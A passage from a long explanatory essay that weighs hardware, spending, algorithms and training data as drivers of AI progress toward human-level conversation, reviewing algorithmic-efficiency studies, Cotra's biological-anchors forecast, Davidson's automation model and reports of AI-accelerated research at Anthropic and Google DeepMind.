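| Training computation keeps growing 4.2-fold a year | 2.9 | 2029 |
| The same growth for two years, then level budgets | 5.0 | 2031 |
| Level budgets from the start | 10.0 | 2036 |
| Budgets halve, then stay level | 11.7 | 2038 |
| Level budgets, and chips improve more slowly | 14.8 | 2041 |

If budgets stay level, only improvements in price-performance close the gap, and price-performance doubles every 1.7 years in the first four rows and every 2.5 years in the last. Halving the budget delays the machine by one doubling, or 1.7 years. Ending budget growth delays it by seven years, which would be enough to move it from just before the wager's deadline to long after it. A permanent end to budget growth is therefore a bigger concern for the forecast than a single bad year.

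The last row allows for the chip industry's dependence on investment. If AI companies stopped increasing their chip purchases, chip makers would have less money for research and the doubling time would probably lengthen. But level spending would still add to the stock of chips for some years, because the old ones keep working, so the dates for level budgets are probably a little late.

Infrastructure booms have often ended badly. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues compare the present boom with those in railways, electrification and the internet companies of the late 1990s, when firms that had overspent went out of business before the technology's benefits arrived. A similar crash would not destroy the chips, and a surviving developer might be able to rent them cheaply. If human-level conversation needed only the computing power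 that already exists, the delay could be shorter than the table suggests.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated a similar delay for software tasks instead of conversation. They measured progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. For spending, they used OpenAI's plans, under which growth in computing slows from about 2028. They projected that, with this slowdown, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. They projected from data up to 2025, so the delays are more useful than the dates.

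The delays they predict are long partly because they assume that a shortage of computing also slows the search for better methods. Researchers test new ideas by training AI models, and with fewer chips they can run fewer tests. In their forecasting model, if computing grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can handle also grows half as fast. As a check, they compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The results roughly fitted the forecasting model, but they did not consider them decisive.

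*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts a milder effect, because companies that cannot get more computing would invest more in improving their algorithms. This forecast is more likely to be right if the main limit on algorithms research is the number of good researchers, since companies could hire more of them with the money they save on chips. If the main limit is the computing available for experiments, a fall in investment would slow hardware and software together.

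## The objection that software advances drive progress

As Kosoy's comparison with GPT-3 suggested, faster hardware would not improve ELIZA's answers. The chatbot picks a key word out of the user's sentence and responds according to a fixed rule, so a computer a billion times as fast would give the same answer sooner. The chatbots of 2000 had more rules but much the same limitation. Critics of hardware forecasts conclude that new methods are the main reason machines can converse, and that forecasts based only on operations per second leave them out.

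ELIZA is good evidence against the claim that hardware is sufficient, but it is also the easiest case for critics of that claim, because it can't use extra computing at all. Some other old methods can, so the share of progress one credits to software depends on which old method one starts from.

### From written rules to trained models

Neural networks are much older than the computers that made them useful. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), a blog post about hardware and AI forecasts, quotes four reasons that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave for why they had disappointed for so long. The sets of labelled examples were thousands of times too small, and the computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers also started training from badly chosen initial values and used the wrong formula for how an artificial neuron responds to its inputs. The last two were software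 mistakes that took little work to correct once someone had noticed them, but nobody could have fixed the shortage of examples or computing power that way.

In 2012 the best language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they struggled to form coherent sentences. The most successful kind of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), dates from 1997. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which looks directly at earlier tokens and calculates how much each one matters for the next prediction. A recurrent network must finish one token before starting the next, but in training a transformer can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits chips with thousands of small processors.

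The first transformers could not hold a conversation. Google's BERT set records on eleven language tasks in 2018, but *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) points out that it could not write a coherent paragraph, and developers had to train it further for each task. Larger models that learned to continue text from the web could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Developers then trained these models to follow instructions and to favor the kinds of replies that people preferred when comparing several. Before this training, a model might respond to a question with more questions, since that is one way a text can continue.

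The persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate took fewer resources than any other improvement because it required no extra training. However, such a prompt only helps a model that can follow its instructions, which ELIZA can't do.

### Measuring better software

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation newer methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that needs half as much counts as twice as good. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected such comparisons from fields including chess, physics simulation and the factoring of large numbers. The gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as the gains from hardware. Chess programs, for instance, gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for around half of that.

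Grace warned that these figures are probably optimistic, because people tend to write about algorithms that are improving quickly. For example, programs that solve a type of logic problem called SAT improved by 5% to 15% a year in regular competitions, but surveys using test problems picked afterwards found much faster progress.

The part of the survey closest to conversation was the least encouraging. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that language software usually levelled off well below human ability and then improved extremely slowly. A program from 1979 could extract about 40% of the facts from certain news stories, and its successors 35 years later extracted about 65%, though the tests were not comparable. Davis's view described the methods of the time reasonably well but was a very bad guide to the next ten years, so a software trend can be as misleading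 as a hardware trend.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured software progress more directly. They trained newer neural networks until each recognised images as accurately as AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. Most of the improvement came from faster learning. The 2019 design needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much computation.

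The result depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The method also can't measure new abilities, because it requires a level of performance that the old program reached. ELIZA can't win 73% of Turing test games with any amount of computation, so nobody can calculate how much less GPT-4.5 needs to do it.

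Language models can at least be compared by their prediction error. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law and assumed that better methods make each parameter (N) and each token of training text (D) worth more every year:

**effective N = N × e^(at) and effective D = D × e^(bt)**

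Here t is the time since a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so the two rates are added together. If parameters and text each became twice as effective every 16 months, effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain from better methods) would double every eight months.

In the best fit, better methods doubled effective computation every 8.4 months, with a 95% range from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The published version gives a wider range, 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence. Projected over 2014 to 2023, better methods were equivalent to about 22,000 times as much computation. Actual training computation grew about a million-fold, which on a logarithmic scale was a little under two thirds of the combined gain. In a second calculation, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the fall in prediction error to larger models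 and more text, and the remaining 5% to 40% to algorithms. They estimated that the transformer was equivalent to about seven times as much computation, or nearly two years of progress.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

No pair of models in that dataset shows a gain close to 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more computation the older version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate reductions. The total stayed below a factor of 100 even with estimates from other studies for improvements they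 did not test.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, all the improvements together raised efficiency by a factor of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and from a better division of computation between model size and training text. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same methods raise efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years.

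If this is right, much of what earlier studies counted as a steady flow of new ideas came from applying a few ideas on ever larger computers. The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of transformers that use a standard modern improvement and grow larger every year. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against those the rate of progress is zero.

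The extrapolation is very long, so a small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the total a great deal. The study's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about one fourteen-thousandth as many as Llama-3.1-405B. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which discusses an earlier version of the study, gives a total of over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. Other researchers have had trouble checking the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from many benchmarks at once, had too few models of different sizes to test whether the gains depend on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several kinds of estimate and finds that the estimate for the part that does not depend on scale is much lower than the others.

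A larger statistical study also suggests that computation matters more than software advances, at least for the best models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models on a test of knowledge and reasoning with their training computation, release date and developer. Methods that spread through the whole field between early 2023 and late 2024 improved scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in training computation would have. Over the same period, the training computation of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, which could account for the entire improvement in the top score.

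The top model at the end of the period was GPT-4.5, whose training computation OpenAI has not published. The 5,000-fold increase is hard to believe, because it implies several times more computation than Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run of mid-2026. But even a 600-fold increase would be far more than 7.5. A more serious limitation is that all these models came years after the transformer, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how much the transformer contributed. Better methods also mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, rather low score fell by a factor of 50.

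The main estimates, converted to yearly rates, are as follows.

| Study | Level of performance | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | prediction error on text | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | prediction error on text, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | score on a knowledge test, shared methods only | about 3.5-fold |
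| Epoch AI's best guess for 2026 | general ability, including training after the first stage | 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) |

Three of the five estimates lie between two and four, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three other estimates that agree closely and argues that they describe different things, since two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely.

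### Why the record cannot separate hardware from software

Suppose performance P depends on the logarithm of computation, h, and the logarithm of software quality, s, and that both grow exponentially. Their logarithms are then straight lines in time:

**P = a·h + b·s, with h = h₀ + g·t and s = s₀ + k·t**

**so P = constant + (a·g + b·k)·t**

The record of performance gives only the slope, a·g + b·k. A researcher who also measures the growth of computing knows g, but infinitely many combinations of a and b·k give the same slope. Suppose computing doubles twice a year and a test score rises ten points a year. If each doubling is worth five points, software contributed nothing. If each is worth two points, software contributed six points a year, and if doublings are worth nothing, it contributed all ten. All three accounts fit the past equally well, but if computing stopped growing, the score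 would rise by zero, six or ten points a year, respectively.

More years of data do not help as long as both lines stay straight. Adding other causes makes the problem worse, because they have been growing too. For example, the staff of AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

Ho and colleagues could partly get around this because their dataset includes large and small models from the same year. If two models use the same methods, the difference between them shows what size is worth. But developers choose the size of a model, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the choice may depend on how good their methods are. In a simplified version of the fit,

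**ln L = constant − β·ln D − c·t − β·ε**

L is the prediction error, D is the amount of training text, c is the yearly improvement, and ε is how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year. Nobody observes ε. If developers with better methods also use more text, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the text, so it overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress, which is c/β. If developers with better methods use less text because they feel less need for it, the fit underestimates β and overestimates algorithmic progress.

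The error could be large. Whitfill reports that controlled experiments, in which the methods stay the same, put β at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means Ho and colleagues overstated progress about ninefold. With the value Hoffmann's team published, 0.28, it would be sevenfold. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two studies differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. In a simulation where true progress was 45% a year, moderate correlations between methods and the amount of text led to estimates ranging from 16.5% to 93%.

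An experimenter can avoid the problem by changing one cause and keeping the other fixed. Retraining an old design with a modern budget changes h without changing s, and training old and new designs with the same budget changes s without changing h. Gundlach and colleagues did both, so their results are more informative than another fit to the historical record, even though their models were small. Shulman, who thinks computing has contributed more than software, has also suggested studying sudden changes in hardware, such as when researchers could first use graphics chips for general calculation. If software quality did not change at the same time, a jump in performance would show the effect of the chips.

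### Does hardware produce the software?

Faster hardware may itself cause software advances, and this important reply to the objection would remain even if gains could be divided perfectly between hardware and software. Hanson noticed how similar the two gains were in several of the fields Grace studied. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* reports his argument that the most plausible explanation is that faster hardware causes better algorithms. Researchers find many methods by trial and error, and faster computers let them try more. Shulman makes the same argument about AI experiments.

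A small example from Hinton's list of mistakes is the choice of formula for how a cell responds to its inputs. Researchers were put off a simpler formula with a sharp corner because theory seemed to require a smooth curve. Trying the simpler formula was more useful than theorizing, since it worked better and people still find it hard to explain why.

The largest developers also need big computers to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The reverse can happen too. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is modest in a very small model, so a researcher limited to small models might have put it aside.

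In the notation above, if hardware helps people find software, then s itself rises with h:

**s = s₀ + c·h, so P = constant + (a + b·c)·h**

Here c is how much software improves for each unit of hardware growth. A retraining experiment measures a, the direct effect of more computation. Hardware's full effect is a + b·c, and no experiment on finished methods can measure c, because researchers have already found those methods. A defender of hardware forecasts can therefore accept every estimate in the table and still say that hardware caused most of the progress.

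This reply is difficult to test. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* suggests that the similar gains in Grace's fields probably come mainly from selection, since people rarely study fields where algorithms have stopped improving. It gives sorting and file compression as likely examples of such fields. Programmers there had the same faster computers as everyone else, so if their algorithms did stall, extra computing does not guarantee better ones. Some advances in AI also came decades after the hardware could run a small version of them. The computers of 2005 would not have prevented someone from devising the transformer, though it would have been hard to show that it was useful.

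Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, gave another reply in his 2019 essay The Bitter Lesson. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build human knowledge of the problem into their programs. Each time, general methods that could use more computing, such as search and learning, eventually did better. On this view, the software that matters is the kind that can make use of more computing, and a forecaster need not predict its details.

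Language models fit Sutton's pattern well. They contain almost no hand-written grammar, and their developers improved them largely by making them bigger. The pattern is a good guide to which kind of method will succeed, but not to when someone will find one that works. The LSTM was also a general learning method, and the transformer came twenty years later.

Kurzweil also answered the software objection in an essay on Edge, where he estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, more slowly than hardware but still exponentially. In 1985, speech-recognition software with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000, and by the time he wrote, a much better program with 100,000 words cost $50. Software products had improved, but the later program also ran on far faster computers, so the comparison mixes the two causes he wanted to separate. Programmers' productivity also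 turned out to matter less than he expected, because the code that trains a language model is short and the model's abilities depend mostly on the numbers it learns.

### Swapping old and new

The cleanest way to compare hardware and methods would be to swap them between two periods. Ho and colleagues describe a group of researchers who did this for SAT problems, running solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999 and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of better software helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. For conversation, the swap is mostly a thought experiment, but the numbers allow a rough estimate of the result.

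Suppose someone in 1998 had known all of today's methods. The fastest supercomputer of the time could have done about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a year at full speed. By the scaling law that Hoffmann's team fitted, a model trained with that much computation has an excess prediction error of about 1.0 per token, eight times Llama's. An ideal judge would recognise its writing after two or three tokens. A human judge who learns 53 times more slowly, the middle guess, would need about 120 tokens, or some 100 words, and so would probably catch the model in a conversation of ordinary length. The scaling law describes the methods of 2022, but even if methods have since become a hundred times as efficient, the judge would need only about twice as much text.

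Better methods would still have helped a great deal. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. He cut its error rate by 60% using modern training techniques while keeping the network the same size.

A visitor from the present would do better to bring a trained model than a textbook. A model with a billion parameters needs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per second to produce one token a second, and the supercomputer was fast enough for hundreds of such conversations at once. It is unclear whether such a small model could pass, since the San Diego and Finnish experiments used much larger ones. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, so the visitor's model would often owe part of its ability to modern hardware.

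Someone today with only the methods of 1998 would need more than written rules, as ELIZA's results on modern computers show. A better choice would be the LSTM, which was a year old in 1998. If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation holds, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would do about as well as a modern design trained with 1/3,360 as much compute, or 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could have finished the smaller training run in a month.

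Surprisingly, an old network on 2023 hardware performs about as well as modern methods on 1997 hardware, and both fall far short of Llama. The comparison somewhat favors the methods of 1998, because the LSTM in the experiments used training practices from 2017. A modern sponsor could also train an LSTM with much more than 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but the gap to a transformer trained with the same compute would be even wider.

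The critics are right that better hardware alone would not have produced a machine that passes, but better software alone would not have either. The gains multiply, so each is worth far more when the other is present, and a machine that lacked either one would still be at the level of the 1990s. Saying that software caused 40% of the progress and hardware 60% is therefore misleading, because such figures describe only how fast each one grew.

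### Training text as a third input

In both exchanges, the researcher also needs training data. Llama was trained on trillions of tokens, and much of the web's text was written after 1998. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data, computing and algorithms as three inputs to AI progress. Most studies that divide progress into only hardware and software count data as software. The model that Ho and colleagues fitted cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better text, because both reduce the computation needed for a given performance.

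The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks the label "algorithmic progress" is misleading because most of the progress comes from better data. Developers used to train on web pages much as they found them, but now they filter the pages heavily, mix sources carefully, and add text written by other models. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including new designs from large laboratories and methods that let models learn by trial and error.

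Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training models with different combinations of recipe and training text. They used one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. On ten fairly easy tests, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped only as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Text therefore explains most of the gain in their experiment. The two gains overlap, however, so the newest recipe and text together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the gains would give.

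Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the fastest supercomputer of 1997 could have done in eleven weeks. This small scale probably favours text, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad pages, whereas a large one can learn from almost everything. Many improvements to the recipes were also meant to keep very large training runs from failing, which doesn't help small runs. Patel and Han suggest that preventing these failures was the main value of work on models, since it let developers use more computing.

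Some of the largest reductions in training computation come from training a model on another model's output. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained to imitate it, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% of the computation to train. Studies that count only the small model's training record this as a thirtyfold gain in software. But someone had to train the large model first, so the method reduces the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability and does little to show how much the first model with that ability will need.

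For a Turing test, the content of the training text matters as much as its quantity. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 could learn to write casually because millions of people had argued, joked and complained on public websites. Chip makers and AI researchers did not produce that material. Hardware did contribute indirectly, because cheap computers and phones put so many people online, but FLOP counts do not include this contribution.

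The supply of text also differs from the other two inputs. Developers can buy more chips and repeat an experiment until a method works, but they can't make people write ten times as much. Patel and Han's gains came mostly from choosing better pages from the same web archive, and such gains are limited. Text written by models may fill the gap, though Patel and Han did not test this. If it can't, the yearly gains in the table will shrink, even if researchers keep finding new algorithms as fast as before.

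## Forecasts that combine hardware, spending and software

Since about 2020, forecasters have answered the objections about money and software by projecting spending as well as hardware, and by counting a better algorithm as if it were extra computing power.

### Adding up the growth rates

The quantity these forecasts project is effective compute:

**effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

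Because the factors multiply, the total number of doublings per year is the sum of the doublings in each factor. If spending doubles once a year and FLOP per dollar doubles every two years, the computation a developer can afford doubles one and a half times a year. The table uses Epoch AI's growth rates for spending and hardware. For algorithms, it uses the rate that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI.

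| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 2.4-fold | 1.26 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.58 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.0-fold | 1.58 |
| Effective compute | 10.7-fold | 3.42 |

At these rates a thousandfold gap closes in 2.9 years. Cheaper hardware alone would take 17.

If spending grows half as fast, doubling every 19 months instead of every nine and a half, effective compute grows 6.9-fold a year and the gap takes 3.6 years to close, only eight months longer. The delay is short because the example assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the slowdown in computing growth, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed, the gap takes 4.4 years to close. If spending stops growing altogether, closing the gap takes 4.6 years with unchanged algorithmic progress and 9.3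 years with the proportional slowdown.

On the middle guess about judges, two hours of human-level conversation requires 60 times as much computation as the largest known training run. By the same calculation, growth from mid-2026 would close this gap in early 2028, or about five months later if spending grew half as fast. The actual gap may already be smaller, because the estimated requirement assumes the methods of 2022. Including more factors in the growth forecast doesn't make the estimate of the requirement more certain.

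### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated the best-known forecast of this kind. It estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cold Takes, a blog that explained the forecast to lay readers, concentrates on AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science. A machine could pass a Turing test and still fall far short of that ability, so the forecast does not predict when AI will converse at a human level.

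Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. She treated the human brain as proof that some amount of "training" produces general intelligence, so she had to decide what counts as the brain's training. Epoch AI's summary lists six answers, which Cotra called biological anchors.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
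| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network that learns from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, tasks of days to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
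| Evolution | all the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

Cotra's medians depended heavily on judgement. For the lifetime anchor, a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds). She set the median about ten thousand times higher because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and because the lower figure implied that systems of 2020 should already have been close to transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

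The three anchors with horizons get 65% of the weight between them. They rest on this product:

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples**

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three to four words. Cotra based the first term on the brain and used scaling laws to estimate the number of examples from the size of the network. The middle term, the horizon, is roughly how much the model has to do before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, the horizon is the length of the sentence, while for a business plan it might be months. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

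She then projected what a developer could afford:

- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- Spending on the largest run rises quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the economic output of the richest country.

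From 2025, these add up to about 1.3 doublings a year, or 2.5-fold annual growth. Under her price assumptions, a billion-dollar training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor requires 75 million times that much compute with 2020 algorithms, or about 19 million times after five years of algorithmic progress. Reaching the lower figure takes about 24 doublings, or nearly 19 years at this rate, so this anchor alone gives a date of about 2044.

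Cotra repeated the calculation for every anchor, with a wide spread around each median, and arrived at an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the model probably overstated the chance that transformative AI would arrive very early, because regulation and other obstacles could delay it. She also expected the model to understate the chance of arrival by late dates, because researchers would by then have found approaches that do not rely on enlarging the networks of 2020.

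In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had underestimated the FLOP a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, but at her growth rates, correcting this brought the forecast forward by only two and a half years. The biggest reason for the update was that she no longer thought a model had to do nearly all the work people do remotely. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because such a system would soon help to build the rest. AI research is an easier skill to train, which made the shorter training horizons more plausible.

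### Which inputs were wrong

It is too early to judge Cotra's predicted date, but several people have checked her inputs. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's measurements. Both forecasters were fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but neither accounted for training runs getting longer. Their worst error was on algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 200%.

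Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on her estimate of how quickly algorithms become more efficient. She based it mainly on Hernandez and Brown's work on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark faster than a broad ability. In frontier language models, efficiency instead improved faster than it had in image recognition. The critic Nostalgebraist had pointed out at the time that the evidence for her estimate was thin, although his main complaint was that the forecast depended on Moore's law.

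Replacing the old growth rates with the measured ones, while keeping the same anchor, moves the medium-horizon date 14 years earlier. Threefold yearly gains from 2020 would have cut the requirement 243-fold by 2025, and growth of 10.7-fold a year closes the remaining gap in about 2030, with a single training run costing around $100 billion.

Astral Codex Ten says algorithms were where "all the action was", which slightly understates the errors in the rest of the model. It also gives the older forecasts' growth as 3.6-fold a year, apparently by mistake, since Cotra's own assumptions multiply to 2.5. Physical computation has been growing by about 1.8 doublings a year, twice the rate Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. But she expected a rush of spending before 2025 and slower growth afterwards, and her starting point was close to the size of Grok 4's training run. It will take some years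 to find out whether she was wrong about spending after 2025.

The corrected algorithmic rate is uncertain. If Whitfill's argument about selection bias is right, progress was slower than even Cotra assumed. A 2030 date from the repaired model should therefore not count as independent confirmation of other people's short forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the related criticism that Cotra entered key growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges. Ranges would have raised the chance of an early date and made the model's sensitivity to algorithms more obvious.

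### When AI does the research

In Davidson's 2023 model, AI systems take over a growing share of tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, and this speeds up the growth of effective compute. Cotra's trends, by contrast, don't depend on how good AI becomes. Astral Codex Ten reports a median of 2043 for Davidson's model and 2053 for Cotra's. It also reports Davidson's estimate that AI would take roughly three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

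A simplified equation shows how the feedback works. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the amount of research effort:

**growth rate of A = c × R × A^(−b)**

The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. With human researchers, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does all the research and its output rises in proportion to A, then R can be replaced by A:

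**growth rate of A = c × A^(1−b)**

Each improvement makes the next one come sooner if b is less than 1, but progress slows down if b is greater than 1, even though machines do the work. In the chip data that Bloom, Jones and colleagues collected, the number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings of density, which corresponds to a b of about 0.2. A value that low suggests progress could accelerate, but software may have a different exponent. Research output will also grow more slowly than A if experiments have to wait for chips.

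Crox updated Davidson's model as well as grading it. Entering Epoch AI's growth rates moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. A further shift to about 2030, nearly half of the total revision, came from assuming that the AI of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Crox admitted that this number was hard to ground in data.

The companies' evidence on this feedback conflicts. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Even if the estimate is right, the speedup could be modest. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35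 times as fast.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a larger effect after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training computation did not cause the increase. Staff using the best internal model felt about twelve times as productive on average. Both figures could be right if other limits, such as computing for experiments, hold people back, but staff may also overrate their own productivity.

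Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The acceleration is also much easier to see when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one can argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged trend.

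If the 1.9 figure is right, and the index rises in proportion to the doublings of effective compute, software progress would have nearly tripled. Effective compute would grow by 6.5 doublings a year instead of 3.4. Computing still supplies only 1.8 of those doublings, so algorithms would have to supply 4.7 instead of 1.6.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment, as a forecasting model in which AI does not speed up its own development would predict. But a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called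 AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

AI could be speeding up progress even if the index stays steady, because its help may be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But partly secret data from one company does not justify applying Anthropic's doubled pace to the whole industry.

### Extrapolating measured ability

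A forecaster can skip the inputs altogether, plot how good AI systems have been and extend the line. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with many benchmarks at once. Its basic assumption is that every model has one level of ability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, so that:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))**

Here k is how sharply a benchmark separates good models from bad ones. The formula allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI rebuilt the statistics behind the index in November 2026. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 that month, five points above the previous record. Extending the trend gives about 188 a year later, but no score on the scale is defined as human level, so a forecaster still has to decide what a model scoring 188 can do.

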